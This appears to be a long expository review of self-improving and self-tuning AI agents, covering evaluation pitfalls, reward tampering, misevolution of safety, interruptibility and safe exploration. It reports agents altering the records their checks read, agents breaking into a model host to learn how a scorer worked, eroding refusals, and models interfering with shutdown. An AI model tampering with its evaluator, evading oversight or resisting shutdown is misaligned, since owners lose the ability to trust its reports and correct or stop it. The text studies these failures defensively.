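Wang and colleagues suspected that Terminal-Bench leaves little for a harness to improve, since a command line and a short instruction are enough for most of the tasks today's models can solve. So they turned to games with unfamiliar rules and plenty of feedback. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to discover each game's rules and goal by playing, and its score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people.

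With a fixed harness and repeated attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 on the 25 public games. When it could also revise its memory, skills and tools during play, it averaged 77.5 with the same budget of 2,000 actions. GPT-5.6 Terra's average rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote useful tools, such as one that compares successive images of the game. On five simulation games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, revising the harness over 12 hours raised the average scores of two models by 6.4 and 3.9 points.

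These are strong results for self-tuning, and the agents started with well-engineered harnesses. But each agent adapted its harness to the game it was playing, much as a self-tuning regulator adjusts to the properties of one motor. The researchers did not test whether a harness revised for one game helps with another.

### A rescue that made answers readable

A comparison that uses fresh tasks and equal computation can still mislead if the starting agent was broken. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) investigated a search for a better harness around a small model trained on data about ageing. At the start, the model could reason before answering, but its output had a low length limit. The search found an apparent fix, which was to rerun the question with reasoning switched off if the model had nearly reached that limit. The gain held up on a second batch of questions.

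An audit then showed that the scoring program could not read any answer from the starting agent on 556 questions. The rescue's gain came from these unreadable answers. This is still an improvement for an owner, because an unreadable answer is a failure. But switching off the reasoning from the start worked about as well at less than half the cost, and the search never included that option.

The audit also found that the program sending the questions had put the correct answers into the preceding conversation. Repeating the experiment could not reveal this, because every repetition contained the same mistake.

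Xu and Chen followed up with four studies whose questions and rules they fixed in advance. Switching reasoning off beat limiting it in 7 of 12 comparisons, mainly by making answers readable. They also planted defects in the test program, one at a time. In 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate, repeating the test gave the same false result, which would have seemed to confirm it.

A gain can also mislead when tuning mostly teaches a model the most common answer, as it did with a larger model, Qwen3-14B. Its accuracy on the ageing questions was 20% with the reasoning switched off, and two tuned harnesses raised it by about 34 points, to 54.0% and 54.5%. But a program that always gave the same answer would have scored 53.9%. On questions about mortality, the tuned agents answered "Yes" at least 94% of the time. On a different benchmark, FPB, tuned harnesses did beat the constant answer, so tuning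 doesn't always have this result.

### Gains that carry over to new tasks

The best evidence for tuning comes from tests on tasks that were not used for tuning. Tian and colleagues found that the two main models they studied did better on unseen travel-planning tasks with tuned harnesses, and that the larger model also did better on unseen website tasks. All three gains were larger than the researchers would expect from noise. They acknowledge that they did not compare tuning with using the same amount of computation for extra attempts, which might have produced some of these gains without a new harness.

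The other good evidence comes from software repair. In the study by Ding and colleagues, Meta-Harness raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate by 33.3 points, and 94% of that gain remained after the deductions. The surviving change detected when the harness could not parse the model's intended action, a problem that can arise in any repair. Both this model and the smaller one whose gain split into three parts kept some of their improvement on new repair tasks.

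Two other models gained four and six tasks out of 48, which is small enough for luck to matter. Ding and colleagues found no shortcuts or extra computation behind those gains, but both models did worse on new repairs than before tuning. Excluding ALFWorld, the gain on new tasks was smaller than the gain on the tuning tasks in 13 of 15 settings, and less than half as large in eight. Choosing the final harness by its score on a separate set of tasks raised the test score in ten of 16 settings and lowered it in six.

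Gains are most likely to last when they come from correcting a general fault in a weak setup, such as failed commands going unreported. They are likely to be smaller for an agent that already runs in a well-developed harness, as the flat result on Terminal-Bench suggests.

### What a credible claim needs

Researchers who report that tuning improved an agent should provide:

- Scores for the original and the final harness on tasks that no part of the tuning has used, including the acceptance of edits. Suppose tuning fixes 7.5% of the tasks and breaks 2.5%. Detecting that 5-point gain four times out of five takes about 300 fresh tasks.
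- A score for the original harness with the same computation per task, plus an account of what the search cost.
- Scores for trivial alternatives, such as always giving the most common answer or changing one obvious setting.
- The number of candidates the tuner tried, and results from repeating the whole tuning process, since a second run can produce a much smaller gain, as AutoSaddler's did.
- An inspection of the inputs, the unreadable answers and the final harness, because a repetition will reproduce any fault in the test program.
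- Test tasks that differ from the tuning tasks in the ways that real work will. For a customer-service agent, these might come from a later month and include a refund policy that the tuner has never seen.

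## What safety problems arise when a system optimises its own operation?

A test program can have accidental faults that nobody notices, but if the system being tuned can change the program or the records it reads, tuning can also create faults and keep them because they raise the score. Even when every measurement is accurate, tuning for one aim can weaken another, such as an agent's refusal to carry out harmful requests. A machine that loses points whenever someone stops it can also learn to avoid being stopped.

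### Three ways to record fewer failures

The number of failures in a record depends on three quantities:

recorded failures = attempts × share that fail × share of failures recorded

Suppose an AI agent handles 1,000 refund requests a week and gets 5% of them wrong, and a checker catches 80% of the errors. The record shows 40 failures. A tuner can halve that number by halving any one of the three quantities:

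| | Requests handled | Share that fail | Share of failures recorded | Recorded failures | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 40 | 50 |
| Fewer failures | 1,000 | 2.5% | 80% | 20 | 25 |
| Fewer attempts | 500 | 5% | 80% | 20 | 25 |
| Less recording | 1,000 | 5% | 40% | 20 | 50 |

If the agent attempts fewer requests, the staff have to handle the other 500. If the checker records fewer errors, just as many customers suffer an error, but the owner hears about fewer of them. The warehouse camera that missed drops at high speed lowered the recorded error count by accident, but a tuner that can edit the checker or the logs can lower it directly.

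A tuner can disable its checker without planning to. If it tries changes at random and keeps whichever gives the fewest recorded errors, it will keep a change that disables the checker, because no real repair can bring the count below zero. Measured performance can also change without any tampering. Xu and Chen traced one gain to answers that the scoring program had previously been unable to read.

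The owner can tell these cases apart by counting the requests separately and having someone review a sample of the jobs with no recorded failure. The example has 980 such jobs after tuning. Five of them contain an error if the agent really improved, and 30 do if the recording got worse. A review of 200 jobs would find about one error in the first case and six in the second.

### An agent that defeated its check

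*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a real system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. The system tests each new version, stores those that can still edit code, and selects from the stored versions to make further changes. Over 80 rounds, the success rate on software repairs rose from 20% to 50%.

In a separate experiment, the researchers used the system to remove a reliability fault. When its input became very long, the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and imaginary results. For example, it might report that all the tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers scored each version of the agent from 0 to 2 on three tasks, according to whether an automatic check found this fault and whether the agent used real tools throughout.

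The highest score achieved without tampering was 1.67. One version reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, but it still had the fault. Against its instructions, it had altered the records the check relied on, so the check had nothing to detect. A tuner that selected by score alone would have chosen this version. The researchers could trace this because the system archives every change to the code.

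They had also hidden the checking functions from the agent. They report that the agent cheated in this way more often when it could see the functions, so hiding them reduced the cheating but did not prevent it. They give no rates and tested only one model on three tasks, so their results show only that the problem occurs.

### Tampering in published self-improvement runs

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examines the published records of five systems to measure how often tampering occurs. It defines tampering as any edit that breaks a condition the results depend on. For example, a stored score must match the measured one, every required test must be present, and the agent must stay within its permitted access. An edit counts whatever the reason for it and whether or not it raised the score, so an honest programming mistake can qualify.

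A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did the auditing. The researchers first tested it on real harness changes into which they had inserted pairs of edits. One edit in each pair was tampering, and the other did a similar job in the same place legitimately. Luna found 74.9% of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the legitimate ones. It then audited the real runs:

| System | What the system modifies | Rounds with at least one flagged edit | A frequent location of the flagged edits |
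|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Agent designs | 84.6% | Running the agent (42%) |
| HyperAgents | Agents and the procedure that improves them | 73.6% | Evaluation (59%) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding agents | 63.1% | Record-keeping (30%) |
| ScientistOne | Research workspaces | 29.6% | Running the task (41%) |
| AFlow | Sequences of model calls | 18.3% | Evaluation (38%) |

These percentages show how often an imperfect auditor raised a flag, and a round can contain many edits. If a round had ten legitimate edits, each with a 6.3% chance of a false alarm, the auditor would flag at least one 48% of the time. With three edits, it would do so 18% of the time, which is about AFlow's entire rate. Ordinary edits probably cause fewer false alarms than the test edits did, because the researchers designed the test edits to resemble tampering. Luna also misses about a quarter of real cases. The rates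 for the top three systems are too high to dismiss, but the exact figures are unreliable.

The flagged edits can also persist for many rounds, which is more worrying. In the two systems that ran for 80 to 100 rounds, the final best agent still contained some flagged edits from the first ten. On average, that agent contained 5.2 flagged edits in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Later versions inherit early edits with the rest of the code, so an owner who checks only the latest change will miss them.

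Better auditors exist, but none is good enough to work alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model, located 86.7% of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the legitimate ones. It cost about 30 times as much as Luna. A small model that the researchers trained for the job located 83.4% of the tampering edits, but it also flagged 81.2% of the legitimate ones.

Random changes and a rule that keeps the best score are enough to produce all the cases above. An agent that can plan may also look for its evaluator. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, an online host for AI models, in July during an evaluation. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

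### When an agent has a reason to tamper

Whether a planning agent has a reason to tamper depends on how it compares its options. Suppose the agent running the warehouse robot can either improve the grip or switch off the camera that counts dropped parcels. If it chooses the plan with the lowest predicted count, it will switch off the camera. If it predicts the drops themselves and judges them by its present goal, it gains nothing by switching off the camera, because the parcels still fall. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the research behind this distinction, including a 2016 result by Everitt and colleagues that an agent can safely modify itself if it evaluates the future with its current goal. The second approach requires an agent that can predict drops as well as counts. A simple tuner that sees only the count cannot do this, so its owner has to protect the camera.

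*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a limit on automatic rules for accepting proposed programs. If a program's behaviour can depend on the rule's decision, there is always a program that would be an improvement if rejected and a step backwards if accepted, so the rule is wrong either way. A more sophisticated rule cannot remove the problem while this dependence is possible, though the theorem does not show how often a tuner would encounter such a program.

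An owner can put the evaluator out of the tuner's reach, but somebody must still be able to correct faults such as the wrong answer keys in τ-bench. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, but a new evaluator takes over only after it is checked against correct answers that don't depend on any evaluator. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests saving a fixed set of agent versions and scoring them all with the old evaluator, the new one and a protected reference. Suppose the new evaluator accepts three versions that the old one rejected. If those versions also pass the reference check, the new evaluator has corrected an error, but if they fail, the test has become easier and the agents have not improved.

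### How tuning for one aim wears away another

Protecting the evaluator doesn't help with aims that it never measures. Suppose an agent's 1,000 tuning tasks are all legitimate, and the agent wrongly refuses 20 of them out of caution. An instruction to complete every request could raise its score by two percentage points. The instruction would also make the agent obey harmful requests, but the tuning tasks include none, so the score reflects only the benefit. This can also happen with the simplest tuners. The gripper that stopped parcels slipping by crushing the boxes had the same problem.

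*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls such unintended harm "misevolution". It tests four ways an agent can change itself: retraining its model, adding to its memory, making or importing tools, and rearranging its workflow (the order in which it calls its models).

To study retraining, the researchers tested models that had learned from coding tasks they set themselves, and others that had learned from planning tasks in environments they generated. Every model became less safe on standard tests, including tests of whether it refuses harmful requests. In longer runs of 200 training steps, with tests every ten steps, safety declined gradually. Safety could decline even when the self-made training material contained nothing harmful. An agent that had trained itself to operate a computer also stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

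To test the effect of memory, the researchers let a coding agent summarise strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. They then put those strategies in its input and asked it to write malicious programs. Its refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points, although the model's weights had not changed.

For workflow, a tuner spent 20 rounds improving the way an agent wrote short programs. The best version produced three answers independently and combined them into one. This seems harmless, but when the request was malicious, the combining step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which could also be the most harmful. The table shows how the memory and workflow agents responded to malicious requests before tuning, after tuning, and after the researchers had added a simple instruction as a remedy:

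| | Before | After | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Instructing the memory agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently recovered only about a quarter of its lost refusals. Instructing the workflow agent's combining step to pay attention to safety recovered a similar share. The damage from retraining was also hard to repair. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

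### A refund that changed an agent's behaviour

An agent with memory can also learn to repeat behaviour that earned good ratings, even when it is unsafe. In another test, Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models a written history of earlier jobs with their ratings, then a new request. The 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one medical case, an agent told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply, because reassurance had earned good ratings before. The models gave unsafe responses in 71.8% of cases on average, and in none when they had no memory. Reminding them that the memories were only for reference lowered the figure to 51.4%.

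The researchers wrote these histories themselves, so 71.8% measures how easily a misleading history influences a model, not how often agents in service would accumulate one. A longer simulation suggests how that could happen. A customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it was offering refunds much more freely, and its safety score had fallen sharply. Each test used only ten requests, but that is enough to detect a change this large.

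### Tools that agents make or import

To test self-made tools, the researchers gave agents two similar jobs in a row. In the first, an agent could write a tool, such as a program that unpacks an archive of files. In the second, a carelessly written tool would be dangerous, for example because the archive contained a trap. Across eight models and 25 kinds of weakness, agents handled the second job unsafely 65.5% of the time. The worst model, GPT-4o, did so 76% of the time. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent skipped a necessary check before using a sound tool.

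Results were worse for imported tools. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular public software projects and offered 371 of these copies to agents as possible tools. The most careful model refused only 7.3% of them. When explicitly told to judge each project's safety first, it refused 69%.

These two results show that agents often make or accept unsafe tools, which is a good reason to inspect a tool before an agent keeps it. Unlike the other results, they don't compare the same agent before and after tuning, so they don't show that tuning made agents more likely to make or accept unsafe tools.

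### Later tests and slow losses

Other researchers have since found similar effects. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) studied groups of agents that developed without outside correction, some through retraining and some through memory. Both kinds became easier to talk into harmful behaviour and more likely to make things up. The agents that used memory lost their resistance to manipulation more slowly than the retrained ones, but their truthfulness declined faster.

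In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the harm began with malicious requests. Agents worked through a mixture of malicious and ordinary tasks, saving useful procedures as "skills", and then did three ordinary tasks in a new session. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method that the researchers tested saved unsafe skills, and 15 repeated the harm in the new session, although nobody asked for anything harmful there. The researchers propose checking every skill both when the agent saves it and when it retrieves it for a later task.

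In *MemEvoBench* (2026), removing the accumulated memory made attacks succeed much less often. But *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* points out that a harmful skill can survive after the records it came from are deleted, so the owner needs to know which skills came from which records.

The owner also needs to regularly test the aims that the tuner isn't optimising. A sudden loss is easy to detect. If refusals fall from 99% to 54%, the agent will obey about nine of 20 harmful requests in a test. A small loss is much harder, since telling 99% from 97% takes about 760 requests per version. Ten such losses would leave the agent refusing only 79%, and a small test could miss each one. Comparing the current agent with the original rather than the previous version solves most of this problem, because about 35 requests are enough to tell 99% from 79%.

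### When an ordered stop counts as a failure

Some safety measures require the machine to stop working. Suppose a machine is due to run for 1,000 hours, and the rules require a two-hour inspection during that time. Nothing else interrupts it. Its availability depends on whether the inspection counts as lost time:

998 / 1,000 = 99.8%

998 / 998 = 100%

Both definitions are reasonable. A hospital that needs the machine at all hours might prefer the first, and a manufacturer who wants to know how often it breaks down might prefer the second. But a tuner responds to them differently. If it controls the inspection schedule, it can gain 0.2 percentage points under the first definition by postponing the inspection.

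A tuner with a long enough planning horizon might avoid the mistake of skipping inspections. Suppose that in one period out of eight, the inspection finds a fault that would otherwise have stopped the machine for 20 hours. Skipping inspections then causes an average of 2.5 hours of downtime per period, compared with two hours for doing them. But if a tuner tries four periods without an inspection, there is a 59% chance (7/8 to the fourth power) that the machine won't break down. In that case, the tuner will record 100% uptime without inspections and 99.8% with them, and stop inspecting.

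The second definition has the opposite weakness. If the machine also breaks down for five hours, its availability is 993/998, or 99.5%. If the tuner can get those five hours recorded as an ordered stop, the figure returns to 100%. The owner should therefore exclude only stops that a person or a fixed schedule has ordered, and report the excluded hours separately.

### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

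A machine that learns from rewards may also eventually learn to prevent people from interrupting it, for example by disabling its stop button, if interruptions reduce its reward (Machine Intelligence Research Institute [MIRI], 2016). In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) examined which learning rules avoid this. They call a learner safely interruptible if it learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions, even when people interrupt it during training.

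Suppose the warehouse robot can take a short aisle, worth 10 points per trip, or a long one, worth 7. On half of its trips down the short aisle, a supervisor stops it halfway, and it earns nothing. Two standard rules learn different lessons from this:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [r + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after the robot takes action a in situation s. The immediate reward is r, the next situation is s′, and η is the step size. The rules differ only in how they value the next situation. Q-learning uses the best action available there, while Sarsa uses a′, the action the robot actually takes.

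With Sarsa, the short aisle is worth the average of 10 and 0, which is 5, so the robot learns to take the long aisle and thereby avoids the supervisor. With Q-learning, the short aisle keeps its value of 10 because the best action at the halfway point is to continue, which is worth 10 however often the supervisor prevents it. The robot therefore keeps using the short aisle. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa needs only a small change, which in this example is to use the action the robot would have chosen if the supervisor had not been there.

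The result holds only if the robot sometimes completes the short aisle, since otherwise it will never learn what continuing is worth. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) requires that interruptions do not take effect every time during learning, and that the robot explores enough. The paper also considers several learners, where interruptions can change what the group learns. If the supervisor stops one robot, for instance, those behind it have to wait and may learn to avoid the aisle, even though the supervisor never stopped them.

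The owner sometimes wants the robot to learn from interruptions. The supervisor may be stopping the robot because people are working in the short aisle, in which case a robot that learned to stay away would be safer. In the earlier self-driving example, a safety driver's decision to take over was evidence that the car had made a mistake. The owner has to decide which stops are corrections that the tuner should learn from and which are orders that should leave its behaviour unchanged.

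The same decision arises for an AI agent whose training scores whole runs. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its jobs when nobody interrupts it. If an interrupted run scores 0, training rewards behaviour that makes interruptions less likely. If an interrupted run scores 1, the agent scores higher by getting itself stopped than by working. A score of 0.8 removes both incentives on average, but not for each job. On a job it has only a 30% chance of completing, the agent would still gain by getting someone to stop it.

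### Planners that foresee a stop

The robot in the example learned to avoid the supervisor because the supervisor had stopped it many times. An agent that can plan might try to prevent the first stop. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, even if nobody designed it to want to survive, because it can't achieve the goal once someone has switched it off. If an agent has a 90% chance of finishing a job because someone may stop it, and a 100% chance if it disables the off switch, then disabling the switch scores higher whatever the job is. By the same reasoning, such a system would resist changes to its goal, including corrections by its owner.

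The argument applies only to a system that can compare plans, can affect the switch, and has a goal that gives no weight to obeying a stop command. A tuner that chooses among twelve speeds meets none of these conditions. An AI agent with access to a computer's command line may meet all three.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes experiments published in 2025 and 2026 in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Fortune (2026) reported that others acted to protect another model from shutdown.

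One reply is that the instructions in the first kind of experiment were unclear. The models had to solve a set of problems and accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, and nobody had told them which mattered more. Researchers repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It complied at once in 84% of runs when they told it to allow the shutdown, and it complied in all 1,000 runs when they told it that the shutdown took priority over everything else. Two OpenAI models also made no attempt to avoid shutdown under the clearer instructions.

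When the shutdown came only after the task was finished, all three models complied every time, even with the original instructions. This is good evidence against a general drive to survive, at least in that test. It fits Omohundro's argument well, because the models resisted when a shutdown would have stopped them from finishing a task. A thousand clean runs don't guarantee obedience, though, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, and clearer wording in the original experiments reduced the resistance without eliminating it. An owner should therefore tell an agent explicitly that a stop order takes priority, and test this in the middle of a job.

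## What would justify letting a system change its own settings?

A stop order limits harm only if someone notices that it is needed, and a tuner may change settings when nobody is watching. The tuner's owner therefore needs good reason to believe a bad change will do little damage before a person or a program reverses it. Engineers make this case by restricting what the tuner may change, keeping trials within a safety limit, providing a fallback that does not depend on the tuner, and testing each change before general use. In fields such as medicine and aviation, they must also convince a regulator.

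### The permitted range

The warehouse robot's tuner may choose any speed from 0.5 to 1.6 metres per second. A complete range also limits how quickly the setting may change and how far it may move from the last value that engineers tested. Suppose the tuner may change the speed once a week, by at most 0.1 metres per second. It could raise the speed from 1.0 to 1.6 in six weeks. If customers take four weeks to report damage, the owner would by then have reports on only the first of the six increases. A second limit, of 0.3 metres per second from the last tested speed, would stop the tuner at 1.3 until engineers had repeated the tests.

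Separate limits on each setting aren't enough when settings interact. A gentle grip may be safe at 0.8 metres per second and a firm grip at 1.5, but a gentle grip at 1.5 could throw parcels. In that case, the permitted range should list safe combinations.

In *Defining AI-Native Systems*, Tan (2026) distinguishes making a decision from having the authority to change how the system makes it. For example, a neural network may control a robot's every movement without having the authority to change any part of the system. Tan describes three grades of authority. A self-tuning system adjusts parameters, a self-rewriting one replaces code behind fixed interfaces, and a self-architecting one can change its overall design. At every grade, people decide what the system is for. Below the highest grade, they also control its objective and the conditions it must never violate.

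These grades measure how much authority a system has to change itself, not how hard the changes are to check. For example, retraining counts as self-tuning because a model's weights are parameters, but it is harder to check than new code. At the highest grade, a new design may also need new tests. Tan argues that people must still be able to audit those tests, which limits how complicated the design can become.

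The tuner must never be able to edit the evaluator, the failure records, the limits, the stop function or its own permissions. For AI agents, Pan and colleagues recommend sending every tool call, request for credentials and outgoing message through a checkpoint that the agent cannot disable. Fixed rules can block clearly forbidden actions, while a second monitor checks for harmful sequences of ordinary actions. Without that monitor, an agent limited to $50 per refund could pay $200 in four instalments. The response should depend on the danger, ranging from extra logging, to a pause or a request for human confirmation, to isolating the system.

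A language model can also propose changes without carrying them out. In their study of communication networks, Zhang and colleagues recommend that the model interpret the operator's request and draft a new configuration, and that other programs verify, authorise and apply it. The owner can give the system more authority over some settings than others. A customer-service agent might adjust its retry limit automatically, change its instructions only after approval, and only recommend changes to the refund policy.

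Sometimes the target itself has to change. If a road becomes slippery, a car that keeps its usual target speed will either become unsafe or fail to reach that speed. *Assured Learning-enabled Autonomy* (Mustafa, Mazouchi and colleagues, 2021) adds a layer above a learning controller that predicts whether the current target will lead to a violation of the safety rules. If the risk rises, this layer changes the desired speed or the weights on different goals, choosing from a set the designer fixed beforehand. The researchers tested the method only in simulation.

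A permitted range can also become too narrow for the conditions. The robot's gripper eventually needed more than its permitted maximum of 40 newtons because its pads had worn smooth. Tan points out that a self-tuning system cannot detect this problem, because it has no authority to judge whether its range is still suitable. A separate detector must signal that help is needed. An alarm could sound when the tuner reaches a limit, but performance may already be falling by then. Tan considers earlier detection one of the hardest unsolved parts of a self-changing system.

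### Trials above a safety limit

Engineers often don't know exactly where in the permitted range a setting becomes dangerous. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, a form of Bayesian optimisation for this problem. It starts from at least one setting known to be safe and tries another only if a pessimistic estimate of its score stays above a safety limit.

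Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used a simple version of the rule:

predicted score − β · standard deviation ≥ safety limit

β determines how pessimistic the estimate is, and they set it to 2.

Take the tuner that scored the warehouse robot's speeds by parcels delivered per hour, minus 100 for every drop. Suppose any score below 40 is unacceptable. The robot has scored 54 at 1.0 metre per second, and the tuner's model makes these predictions for higher speeds:

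| Speed (m/s) | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Pessimistic score | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 53.1 | 4.4 | 44.4 | Yes |
| 1.2 | 51.3 | 7.1 | 37.0 | No |
| 1.3 | 49.5 | 8.7 | 32.2 | No |

The ordinary optimiser chose 1.3 metres per second because the score there might have been very high, but SafeOpt rules that speed out because the score might also be very low. From the allowed settings that could prove to be the best or could show that more settings are safe, SafeOpt tries the one whose score is most uncertain. Here 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second tie because they are equally far from 1.0.

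Suppose the tuner tries a speed of 1.1 and scores 56. If scores at speeds 0.2 apart have a correlation of 0.7, the predicted score at 1.3 rises to 53.3 and its standard deviation falls to 6.5. The pessimistic score is now 40.3, so SafeOpt may try 1.3 next. If 1.1 had scored only 54, the pessimistic score at 1.3 would have been 37.7, still too low.

SafeOpt also needs a safe starting point. Before the first trial in the example, the pessimistic score was 45 − 20 = 25 at every speed, so the rule would have allowed none of them. The safety limit must also be lower than the starting score, or no neighbouring setting could qualify. Even then, SafeOpt may miss the best setting, because it cannot reach a better speed through safe trials if a range of dangerous speeds lies in between.

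Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a real quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. The tuner adjusted two numbers that controlled how the aircraft moved one metre sideways. It could choose from 10,000 combinations, some certain to cause a crash. Over 30 trials it found a faster, smoother response than the poor initial controller gave, and no trial fell below the safety limit. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with an unstable combination.

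### Where the SafeOpt guarantee fails

Sui and colleagues proved that SafeOpt stays safe with high probability, but the proof needs a much larger β than 2. In the notation above, their formula is

β² = 2B + 300 · γ · (ln(t/δ))³

B limits how irregular the score can be, γ measures how much information the trials can provide, t is the trial number, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 1, β is at least 280 at the thirtieth trial, so no prediction for an untried speed could pass such a test.

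Engineers therefore usually choose β by habit. If β is 2 and scores are normally distributed, a setting that only just passes the test has only a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. But if a tuner made 30 independent trials at such settings, the chance that all 30 were safe would be about 50%.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, ran 10,000 simulations of SafeOpt on one artificial function with β = 2, and 2,862 of them broke the safety limit. The tuner's model had the right form and the right noise level, so a real machine could do worse. The risk also varies widely between functions. In a separate test of 100 functions, the true values left the model's predicted range in 27% of data sets on average, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. The model must have been reliable for some functions and almost useless for others, and an owner could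 not easily tell which kind their machine resembled.

Newer formulas give much smaller values of β, but they still require B, which engineers can rarely work out. Fiedler and colleagues propose replacing it with a limit on how quickly the score can change. For a single measurement, the rule becomes

measured score − largest measurement error − L · distance ≥ safety limit

Suppose the robot's score changes by at most 60 points per metre per second, and the measured score is never wrong by more than 4. The tuner may then change the speed from 1.0 metre per second by up to 0.17, since 54 − 4 − 60 · 0.17 is about 40. An owner can understand L, the limit on how fast the score changes, more easily than B, but measuring L could require the unsafe trials that the method is supposed to prevent. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) suggests using a simulation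 or a sensitivity analysis, although either may be inaccurate for the real machine.

The noise can also break the assumptions. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, point out that most safe methods assume noise of constant size with few extreme values. The robot's drop counts don't fit this description, since the standard deviation for a batch of 10,000 parcels is about 3 at 1.0 metre per second and about 7 at 1.5. Tokmak and colleagues' method allows for such differences, but they tested it only on artificial examples and a simulated robot arm.

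As parts wear, old measurements become misleading, and a speed that was safe in January may be unsafe in June. A tuner can discard old measurements or include time in its model, but either method requires a rough estimate of how fast the machine changes. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) still lists both safety during tuning and retuning after a change as research directions.

Finally, SafeOpt protects only against harm that the score measures. If the robot hits a person once every few months, a week of parcel counts probably won't reveal it. SafeOpt can reduce the number of bad trials, but a separate mechanism has to stop the machine when a trial goes wrong. *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026) combines stability checks before each trial with a detector that ends the trial if the robot's motion starts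 to diverge.

### A fallback controller and the last moment to switch

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and other computer scientists developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. The complex controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches to the simple one when the machine is close to danger. The complex controller can therefore change without a complete proof that it is safe. Safety depends on the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, so the tuner must not be able to alter any of them.

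The monitor has to act while the fallback can still recover. Suppose the robot is approaching the edge of a loading dock and the fallback simply brakes. The latest point for switching is

distance to the edge = v · t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t is the time that the monitor and the switch take, and a is the deceleration. With t = 0.3 seconds and a = 0.8 metres per second squared:

| Speed | Floor | Latest distance for switching |
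|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | Dry | 0.9 m |
| 1.6 m/s | Dry | 2.1 m |
| 1.6 m/s | Wet, with half the deceleration | 3.7 m |

A monitor that always switches to the fallback one metre from the edge is safe at 1.0 metre per second on a dry floor. At 1.6 metres per second, it would let the robot go over the edge at about 1.3 metres per second, even if the monitor, the switch and the brakes all worked as designed. So when the tuner changes the speed, the monitor must also change its switching point. Switching earlier is safer, but if the monitor is too cautious, the fallback will control the robot most of the time and the tuning will bring little benefit.

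People make poor fallbacks when time is short. If a supervisor needs five seconds to understand an alarm, a robot moving at 1.6 metres per second travels eight metres in that time. Tan draws the same lesson from self-driving cars. A car that relies on its driver has to recognise that it is about to leave the conditions it can handle, early enough for the driver to take over. This proved so difficult that building cars that can stop safely by themselves became the more practical goal.

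For software, Tan pairs each new program with a verified older one that uses no AI. The worst result should then be no worse than the older program's, provided the switch happens within a known time, is reversible, and leaves data the old program can use. For example, if a new version of an accounting program has converted its records to a format the old version cannot read, the old version is no longer a safe fallback.

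Stopping an AI agent after it has paid a refund or deleted a file is often too late to prevent harm, so the check has to happen before the action. The agent's fallback might be to save its work and pass the job to a person. Pan and colleagues recommend limiting early use to tasks that a person confirms, such as finding records of similar failures, and restricting irreversible actions until the controls have been shown to work in service.

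### Accepting a change and undoing it

A successful trial doesn't justify keeping a setting permanently. Pan and colleagues propose treating each retained self-update as a repair, after which the evidence for the old version may no longer apply. If a prompt, model, tool, skill or workflow changes, engineers must document the change and retest every part it could affect. A new retry limit might need a few tests of tool failures, while a retrained model could need the whole test programme, because nobody can say which abilities the training left unchanged.

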